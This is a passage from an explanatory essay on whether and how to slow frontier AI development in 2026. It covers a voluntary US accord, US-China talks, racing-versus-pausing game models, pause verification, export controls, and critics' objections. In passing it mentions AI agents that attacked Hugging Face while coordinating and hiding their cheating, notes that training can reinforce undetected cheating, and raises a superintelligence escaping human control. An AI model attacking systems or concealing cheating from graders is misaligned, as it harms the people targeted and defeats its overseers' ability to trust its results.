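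Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories accepting that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement critics already distrusted at Anthropic.

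The accord sets no limit on the speed of development. A board committee could delay a release by insisting that the company fix a fault first, but boards could do that before the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. In official American documents, the term now covers ordinary AI as well as systems that exceed human ability. This could make bans harder to explain, because a voter who calls chatbots "super intelligence" may think Sanders and Casar want to ban them.

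### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, at the end of Xi's visit, the United States announced two agreements with China on AI. The governments would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and open a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which do not mention slowing AI development and are almost identical except that the Chinese one refers to "AI".

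Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. He thinks each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report. None of the accord's four layers requires any reporting to the government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

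On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, the main result on AI was narrower. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

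Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes no shared testing methods or working alert channel. Trump told other leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

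After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought its limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He still saw some value in the talks, which could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. A government that will not tell its rival about a runaway agent is unlikely to let the rival's inspectors into its data centres, so the alert channel is a fairly easy way to test whether further cooperation is possible.

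### The case against slowing down alone

If the United States stopped training frontier models for two years and China carried on, Chinese companies would probably match American models and then pass them. China's armed forces and intelligence services could use the better models to find flaws in American computer systems, plan operations and design weapons. Customers around the world would start buying Chinese AI, and the revenue would pay for the next generation of models. If AI were doing much of the research by then, China might pull further ahead each month, and the United States might be unable to catch up after the pause.

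If the United States banned superintelligence and China did not, the danger that led Americans to stop would remain, because a superintelligence that escaped human control in China would threaten everyone. Americans would also have given up their lead and would have less influence over how carefully anyone built such a system. Someone who fully accepts the case for a ban can therefore still oppose an American ban that China does not join.

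The stated goals of Chinese companies give this argument some support. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. Bessent makes a more immediate version of the argument, saying that keeping the lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are already using in cyberattacks.

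This argument applies only to slowing down alone, but many campaigners ask for a pause that would begin only when others join. Someone who also opposes a joint pause has to believe that China would refuse, that it would cheat, or that the potential gains are worth the danger.

### When racing pays: a two-country example

A simple game with invented numbers shows how the danger changes the argument. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5 points. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 3, because neither gains a lead and both spend heavily.

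Racing may also cause a catastrophe that harms both countries, whoever builds the system. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and each country would lose *L*, then each country's payoff falls by the expected loss, *pL*, whenever either of them races. For example, if the probability is 10% and the loss is 20, *pL* is 2.

| What the countries do | No danger (*pL* = 0) | Moderate danger (*pL* = 2) | Great danger (*pL* = 5) |
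|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races | 8 for the racer, 1 for the other | 6 for the racer, −1 for the other | 3 for the racer, −4 for the other |
| Both race | 3 each | 1 each | −2 each |

When *pL* is 2, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 5 each if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to hold back would be worthless unless someone could punish a country for breaking it. The objection about China is correct whenever *pL* is below 3, because the extra 3 points from racing alone outweigh the danger.

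The incentives change when *pL* is above 3. If *pL* is 5, a country whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 5 by also holding back and 3 by racing, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement. But if the rival races, the country gets −2 by racing and −4 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the countries could get stuck in a race that both would like to end.

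The amount of trust they need depends on the danger. A country that holds back gains *pL* − 3 if its rival does the same and loses 2 if the rival races. Holding back is therefore the better choice when the chance that the rival holds back is above 2/(*pL* − 1). A country would have to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival if *pL* is 4, more than half sure if it is 5, and more than one-fifth sure if it is 11. Inspections could provide some of this confidence.

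Two governments may also disagree about *pL*, and a single sceptical government is enough to cause a race. If one thinks *pL* is 2 and the other thinks it is 5, the first will race regardless, and the second, expecting this, will race too. Trump's description of the technology as almost completely good suggests he would choose a low number.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and a country chooses more than once. But the example shows that the two sides would have to settle whether the expected loss is larger than the gain from racing alone.

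### A model in which holding back alone can pay

Roussel and colleagues studied the same choice in a more detailed model, published in May 2026 without peer review. In their model, a country that races has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They vary the severity of that catastrophe, the size of the lead, the value of winning, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. A severity of 2 means that the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

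They then sort the results into four "worlds". Both countries race in Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. Trust has the same two stable outcomes as the example with a *pL* of 5. In Subversion, the leading country pauses while the one behind it sees a chance to overtake and races.

Working through their formulas for two equally capable countries, with a winner that takes everything and fairly little uncertainty, gives these results:

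| Cost of catastrophe, where a safe win is worth 1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| From about 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, even if each expects the other to race |

The last row has no equivalent in the simple example, where a country whose rival races always does better by racing too. They differ because a country in the model that pauses against an equally capable racing rival still has about an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and it then builds it safely. By pausing, it makes a catastrophe a little less likely. If the country stopped frontier development completely, that chance would be zero, and racing would again be the best reply to a racing rival, as in the example.

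The result therefore supports careful development better than it supports a complete halt. Someone who believes extinction is ten times as bad as victory is good could use it to argue for slowing down even if China did not, as long as American companies kept working on AI.

A country's lead also affects when it would pause. Suppose one country would win 88% of the time if both behaved the same way. Once the cost passed about 1.4, it would pause regardless of what its rival did, but the rival would keep racing until the cost reached about 3.6. American opponents of a pause fear this situation, in which a responsible leader stops and the follower catches up. In the model, the leader accepts that risk because it would probably still win, but an actual president might find that decision hard to defend.

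Roussel and colleagues conclude that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments increasingly see loss of control of AI as harmful. Their evidence includes the AI safety summits and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. The American government of 2026 does not fit this trend well, because it prefers a voluntary accord and rejects international rules. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model treats each country as a single rational player, although a president may care more about the next election than about a danger ten years away.

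### How large is the American lead?

McGuire says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. There is no agreed measure of the lead. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, close to MIRI's estimate of six. The lead in chips seems to be much longer. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind".

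A seven-month lead would allow the United States to delay its progress by about seven months before China drew level. It could stop completely for seven months, or work at half speed for 14 months and make only seven months' worth of progress. Anthropic's six-week delay fits easily within such a lead, but the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September does not.

Both calculations assume that Chinese companies would keep their current speed. If they learn a lot from American models, by studying published methods or training on the models' answers, an American slowdown would slow them too. But they might speed up if they saw a chance to take the lead.

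### What Chinese officials and researchers say

Xi talks more about controlling and sharing AI than about slowing it. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July he told an AI conference in Shanghai that development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) adds that he encouraged countries to use open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create new injustices.

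Campaigners for a pause share the goal of human control, but Xi has not said he would give up any progress to achieve it. His support for open-source AI would also make a later pause harder, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. China also has a strategic reason to be reluctant, because a pause that froze both countries at their current level would leave the United States ahead.

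Some Chinese researchers have gone further than the government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They argued that governments must be ready to halt development of AI systems that show worrying capabilities. At a meeting in Beijing the same year, Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

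These statements show that people in China also fear losing control of AI. But the senior academics who made them do not decide what Alibaba trains, and they made both statements two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The statements are evidence that American negotiators would find people in Beijing who understand the problem, and much weaker evidence that the Chinese government would sign a treaty.

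### How inspectors could verify a pause

A pause with China would need some way to catch cheating. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how inspectors could enforce a system like his MIRI colleagues' draft treaty, which would limit training compute and require monitoring of data centres. The inspectors would mostly carry out three kinds of checks.

| Check | How it would work | What it would miss |
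|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors follow new chips from the factories to data centres, and the chips report their own location | Smuggled chips, secret stockpiles and chips at military sites |
| Inspecting data centres | Inspectors, cameras and monitoring devices check that nobody is training a prohibited model | Hidden data centres, monitoring devices that someone has tampered with, and training spread across many small sites |
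| Reporting large training runs | Developers declare runs above a limit, and officials interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | Secret runs, dangerous models trained below the limit, and improvements that need no large training run |

Counting new chips is the easiest of these because few factories make them. Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. A government might also hide some chips before the count began, so that it could keep developing AI if the agreement failed.

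An inspector in a data centre would have to distinguish AI training from ordinary use without learning all of the owner's secrets. Barnett says the devices for doing this need to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. If the United States and China did not trust the devices, they could switch off the chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. A shutdown is much easier to check, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

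Each check could cover some of the others' gaps. To train a frontier model in secret, a country would have to keep tens of thousands of chips out of the count, hide a site's power use, and employ leading researchers without anyone questioning their absence. Satellite images and supplier records would help inspectors look for such a site. Military data centres are the hardest case, because even an honest government may refuse to let a rival's inspectors inside.

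Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI models are harder to count than missiles, though, because they can be copied onto a disk.

Verifying a slower pace might be harder than verifying a pause, though Barnett says both need much the same monitoring. Amodei's proposed waiting period would allow a company to use a new model for safety work but not to improve its successor. An inspector would have to know what the company was using the model for, and counting chips or training runs would not reveal that.

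### Why verification may get harder

The main problem is that training keeps getting more efficient. MIRI's draft treaty put the yearly improvement at a factor of three, but Barnett cites estimates as high as 60. Suppose a model needs 100,000 chips today. After three years at the lower rate, a developer could train an equally capable one in the same time on about 3,700 chips. At the higher rate, a single chip would be more than enough, and inspectors could not find it. The range is so wide that nobody can say how many years a limit on compute would remain useful.

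Companies are also publishing better methods for training one model across many separate sites, which would help a cheat keep each site below the size that inspectors monitor. More chips are going to smaller countries, though most remain in large American data centres.

Inspectors face a much harder task once someone has trained a dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training, but it can run on a small cluster. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Training normally leaves many copies on different machines, and a company could not prove to a foreign inspector that it had deleted every one. A model that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain, because its owners could secretly use it to find better training methods.

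Barnett distinguishes between changes that governments can reverse and changes they probably can't. Leaders who refuse inspections today could change their minds next year, but nobody can make researchers around the world forget an efficient training method. He thinks governments will get no clear warning before it is too late. He therefore wants them to start tracking chips and developing monitoring devices now, and to share information with their rivals, even if they never decide to pause.

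This is a good argument for modest preparations, and it resembles what the AI companies' employees asked for in July. It is a weaker argument for acting quickly, because someone could have made it in any recent year. Some preparations would also have side effects. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large companies instead, since inspectors could monitor a few big sites more easily. Campaigners who object to the power of big technology companies would probably dislike that.

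### Why some supporters of pacing want tighter export controls

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Trump administration issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies from China and certain other countries access to computing power equivalent to more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies that meet reporting rules are exempt. China itself can still buy Nvidia's weaker H200 chip under licence.

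*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department trying to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The government did not present the rule as part of a plan to slow AI, but Amodei and Barnett, who both want to be able to slow AI, also support strict controls.

Amodei wants to slow American companies without giving China the lead. If a seven-month lead allows seven months of delay, export controls that stretched the lead to 14 months would allow twice as much. Barnett is more concerned with verification. He wants governments to enforce export controls and stop smuggling so that fewer chips end up where nobody can count them. He would also keep chip-making machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later.

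The new rule still leaves room for large training runs. At half their top rated speed, 750 H100s could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 in about two months, or reach the 10^25 operations in Sanders and Casar's bill in about five months. A Chinese company might also rent chips at several unconnected sites, staying below the limit at each.

Export controls could make an agreement with China less likely. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the main disputes the two leaders left unresolved. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests another difficulty, because a wider gap between the countries makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing to join. The follower accepts a mutual pause once the harm from a catastrophe passes about 1.6 in the model's units if the countries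 are equal, but 3.6 if the leader would win 88% of the time. Supporters of controls can answer that Washington could offer to relax them in return for inspections.

China may also respond by making more of its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build a domestic chip industry. If it succeeded, the United States would lose much of its power over China's AI development, and inspectors counting new chips would need access to Chinese factories too.

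## The argument that slowing down does more harm than good

Some people who fear AI still oppose slowing it down, because they think a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held a week-long debate on the question. Nearly all the contributors thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause would involve and whether it would help.

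### The case that a pause would backfire

The main essay against a pause was *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) by Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI. Belrose expected that a pause would make alignment research worse, cause AI to improve in a sudden jump when the pause ended, and move development to people who cared less about safety.

She distinguished between the pause that campaigners would design and the one that governments would probably adopt. In her view, the latter would cover only some Western countries and would not restrict chip development. Illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad, and the least cautious researchers would work remotely for companies in other countries. Legal companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, while safety researchers might need a permit for each experiment. As the other countries caught up,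 governments would come under pressure to end the pause quickly, although a gradual end would be safer.

Belrose admitted that some of these predictions were probably wrong. Most of them also assume that a capable country stays out of the pause, which many supporters of a pause were trying to prevent. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, for example, wanted "a multilateral agreement centered on countries and international corporations", as he wrote in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (Bensinger, 2023). Others saw a national pause as a stop-gap until governments had negotiated something stronger. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap did not guarantee a global agreement would follow. She would oppose a global pause too, because she feared the powers needed to enforce it.

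Belrose also thought that campaigners had to prove their case, since governments do not pause most new technologies. One reader of her essay replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. That is a good reply on the burden of proof, but a pause could still be harmful even if AI is dangerous.

### Can anyone slow down a useful technology?

A cruder objection is that someone will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts answered this three months before the open letter, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She listed technologies that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons despite their likely economic value, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. As far as she knew, many countries had avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement.

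A valuable invention can go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to assume.

Her examples show that restraint is possible, though AI is a harder case than most of them. Cloning, for instance, never had an industry with hundreds of millions of customers behind it. Another of her examples supports the case against slowing down, because it shows that a government can delay something useful for decades and that the delay can do great harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year.

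Grace is not worried that regulators understand too little about AI, because obstructing an activity takes much less knowledge than making it go well. That may be true of a broad slowdown, but clumsy rules would probably also obstruct safety research and medical AI, which is part of what Belrose feared.

### How a pause could lead to a sudden jump

The *overhang* argument is about the chips that companies accumulate while they are not allowed to use them for training. Suppose the compute available for a single training run grows fivefold each year, and a company would normally train a larger model every three months. The table compares steady development with a one-year pause, setting the compute used in the last run before the pause to 1.

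| Months since the last run | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | None |
| 6 | 2.2 | None |
| 9 | 3.3 | None |
| 12 | 5 | 5 |

After a year, the company can train an equally large model with or without the pause. But with the pause, it goes from a model of size 1 to one of size 5 in a single step, and nobody has studied the three models in between. A two-year pause would allow a 25-fold step. More efficient training methods would make the step larger still. If efficiency improved threefold in a year, which is the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, the first run after a one-year pause would be worth 15 times the last run before it.

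This matters most to people who think that safety depends on gradual progress. When progress is gradual, each new model is only a little stronger than the last, so developers can correct its faults with methods they have already tested. Belrose thinks almost all the danger of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps.

The jump would be much smaller if companies bought fewer chips during the pause. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which is an increase of only about a third per year. Most of the fivefold growth in the example must therefore come from companies buying more chips. A company barred from training models would have less reason to buy them, although it would still need some to serve its customers. If the pause slowed yearly growth from fivefold to 1.5-fold, the first training run afterwards would be no bigger a step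 than usual. A limit on chip production or new data centres would have the same effect.

Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they doubled the permitted size of training runs every three months, the limit would catch up with the available chips after about 17 months. Belrose doubts that politicians would stick to such a schedule once the pause had become a partisan issue. Engineering difficulties might also slow the jump, because very large runs are hard to manage and companies learn how to do them from somewhat smaller ones.

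Anthropic's six-week delay poses a much smaller problem. At fivefold yearly growth, the company could start a training run about 20% larger after the delay than it could have in November.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

Belrose pointed out that alignment researchers had already been through something like a pause. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general AI system to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory. In her view, they achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. She expected a pause at the level of GPT-4 to have the same effect, because plausible theories would become orthodoxy if nobody could test them.

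The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents supports part of this argument, because researchers limited to GPT-4 could not have studied how hundreds of capable agents coordinate and hide their cheating. But Belrose also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned, and she expected training to remove secret plots. The usual training method, *gradient descent*, repeatedly adjusts all of a model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. She argued that it would tend to eliminate a plot because the plot would not help the score. Cheating does improve a score if the graders fail to notice, so gradient descent can strengthen it.

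Much of this objection no longer applies. Researchers in 2023 had few dangerous behaviours to study, but Amodei now describes the current models as a gold mine for alignment research, so researchers would have plenty to do during a pause today. Opponents of a pause can reply that the next serious problem will appear only in the next generation of models. But they could say the same about every later generation, so they need some way to decide when to stop.

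In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests pausing after someone has built a superintelligence but before its general release, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research would speed up greatly once researchers could examine the actual system, so a pause would achieve more then than now. Safety progress would be fastest for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower for several years after that. Grace considers a similar possibility, that a country with a limited lead should save its delay for later.

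These phases are assumptions, and Bostrom has no data on them. His plan also asks people to stop when temptation is greatest, because they would already have a finished system that could give its owner enormous power. Someone might steal it, or the owner might use it in secret. Barnett considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Anyone who agrees with him would rather stop before such a model is built.

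### The lives that a delay would cost

The investor Marc Andreessen made an angry version of the argument about lost benefits in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed at all, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". One can estimate how many people would die because of a delay and compare that number with how many the delay might save.

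About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. If a superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion).

Whether a year of safety work could achieve this depends on how large the danger is to begin with.

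| Chance of extinction without the delay | How much of that risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 4% of it |
| 10% | About 7% of it |
| 2% | Over a third of it |
| 0.5% | More than all of it, so the delay cannot pay |

Much of the dispute about lost benefits comes from disagreement about the risk of extinction. On these numbers, someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% should support a year's delay even if it reduces the risk only slightly, while someone who puts the risk below 0.7% should oppose the delay however good the safety research is.

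The break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change:

- If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the delay would need to cut the risk by just 0.07 points.
- If AI gave people ten more years instead of preventing death, the figure would be about 0.15 points. Those who died during the delay would miss ten years each, while extinction would cost an average person perhaps 50 years, the 40 they had left plus the extra ten.
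- If extinction also counted as the loss of 100 billion future people, the figure would fall below 0.06 points.
- If the pause increased the risk, for example through an overhang, it would cost lives both ways and no number of future people could justify it.

A delay would still do harm even if new medicines were introduced slowly, because cures that first arrive a year later will probably also reach the last patient a year later.

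The sum leaves out harms short of extinction, such as a dictator using AI to stay in power forever. It also leaves out poverty and illness that AI might relieve without saving a life, and other dangers that a superintelligence might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. It assumes that only a superintelligence could prevent these deaths. Grace thinks narrower AI could help a lot with medicine and ageing, and most campaigns would allow that work to continue. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of a superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach people around the world.

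### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas supporters of a ban often compare it to Russian roulette. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, building it immediately would increase life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years gives an average of 42 years.

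The figure is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. With a life expectancy of 60 years after the operation, his formula gives a limit of 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good. Bostrom recognises that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so his later models give less value to each additional year.

The 97% figure also applies only to a choice between building a superintelligence now and never building it. If people can wait while it becomes safer, the best time depends on how quickly the risk falls. A simplified version of his model, with a starting risk of 50%, gives these results:

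| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | None | 50% |
| 10% of its current level | About nine years | About 19% |
| 50% of its current level | About four years | About 3% |

A shorter wait is better when progress on safety is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is usually best to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, and in some it is best to speed up before then.

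One of his simplifications makes waiting look more harmful than it is. His model assumes people have 40 years left on average, and has 1 in 40 of them dying each year from the start. Today's figure is less than 1 in 100, because most people are still decades from old age. With today's death rate, the best delay in the second row would be about 20 years instead of nine. A realistic answer would lie somewhere in between, since people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

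The comparison with surgery also obscures differences in people's interests. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch of superintelligence than young and comfortable people do. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including children and people who objected.

In the paper, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He mentions his 2003 work, which showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if they reduced the risk of extinction. When he posted the new paper on a forum, he warned that it left out other important factors. One reader expected people to quote it as general support for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its moral viewpoint all things considered, but that it might be part of a more complicated view.

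Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, summarised the paper that February in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026). He wrote that on this view it is favourable to develop superintelligence under most circumstances. The summary is fair, but people repeating it could easily leave out "on this view".

### Who would enforce a pause?

Belrose fears that a government strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny, which she considers as bad as extinction. Such a government would have to know where the chips were and how people were using them. According to Barnett, it would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months.

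Supporters of a treaty can reply that countries already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world government. But nuclear inspectors look for uranium and centrifuges, while anyone enforcing limits on AI research has to judge ideas and software. The danger to freedom grows with the length of the pause, because a six-month limit on large data centres would need far less surveillance than a ban that still had to work when people could train dangerous models at home.

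Leaving AI development unrestricted could also concentrate power. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, a handful of executives could end up with more power than any government. A treaty organisation that answers to many governments would also be powerful, but it seems easier for citizens to remove than a company's board. A single government that paused everyone else but kept developing AI for itself would be worse than either.

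Bostrom lists a national security exemption among the ways a pause could go wrong. The exemption would push AI work from companies into the armed forces, where the public sees less of it and people might use it for a coup. Governments would probably ask for such an exemption, so negotiators may have to choose between a weak treaty and no treaty.

### What would happen to open models?

An open model is a model that anyone can download in the form of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. A limit on training affects open and closed models in the same way, but other rules are much harder on open ones. For example, Amodei's waiting period depends on a company keeping a new model away from research on its successor. Once the weights are public, anyone can use the model for that research the same day, and evaluators embedded in the company could not stop them. A strict pacing law might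 therefore prohibit open frontier models altogether.

A rule against open models would make it harder for outside researchers to study and modify a model's internals. Belrose thinks this kind of access makes AI easier to align than a child or a pet. The rule would also make small companies and poorer countries more dependent on a few American firms, which would benefit commercially whatever the rule's purpose.

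The main argument for restricting open models is that a mistake would be permanent. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but Barnett thinks the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. A sensible compromise might leave models open below some level of danger, though the limits on training in MIRI's treaty and in Sanders and Casar's bill already differ by a factor of ten.

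### A critic after the Hugging Face attack

After the incidents of 2026, some people still doubted that a pause would help. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes an online conversation between a supporter of a pause and a contributor to Anima Labs who uses the name antra. Antra agreed that AI was developing too fast but thought a pause would make matters worse.

Antra's best argument is that a pause at the frontier would give small developers a reason to look for a new way to build powerful AI. At present they have little reason to try, because they expect the leading companies to get there first, and a pause would remove those competitors. Antra also expected the threat of regulation to send chips to the black market, and doubted that anyone could prevent violations for more than three or four years.

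Antra also compared AI with weapons of mass destruction. A government has to reveal such weapons to deter an enemy, but it can benefit from AI in secret, which makes cheating more tempting. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer strong inspections to a promise.

The rest of Antra's argument is less convincing. Antra expected lobbyists to ruin any regulation passed in a panic, and gave good rules a 50% chance at best. The conversation included no evidence for that estimate or for the supposed number of untracked chips. Antra also values some futures in which humans have lost power, which is what most people who want a pause are trying to avoid. The supporter became more doubtful about a hasty pause, but still wanted governments to prepare a slowdown and a treaty.

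### Which objections apply to which demand

Critics often argue against "slowing AI" in general, although most of their objections are much stronger against some demands than others.

| Objection | Pacing | Pause | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Weak, if companies keep training and limits rise gradually | Strong, if chips accumulate and the pause ends suddenly | Weak while the ban holds; strong if it collapses |
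| Safety researchers need better models | Weak, since new models still arrive | Weak for a short pause now; stronger for a long one | Researchers can study weaker systems but not a superintelligence |
| Lost benefits | Months of delay, possibly more | Depends on the length of the pause | Potentially every benefit that only a superintelligence could bring |
| Power of the enforcer | An agency could abuse its discretion over companies | Chip tracking, and research controls if the pause lasts | Strongest, because enforcement may have to continue indefinitely |
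| Harm to open models | Strong for frontier models, weak for others | Depends on the training limit | Grows as ordinary models get closer to the prohibited level |

Campaigners can reduce each of these problems, but sometimes only by making another worse. A limit on chip production would shrink the overhang, but it would also reduce the computing power available for medicine and give the authorities more to control. A short pause would need less surveillance and cause fewer deaths, but it would leave less time for safety research. Under pacing, companies keep building stronger models. This avoids most of Belrose's objections, but it is also why people who expect the next few models to be dangerous think pacing offers too little protection.
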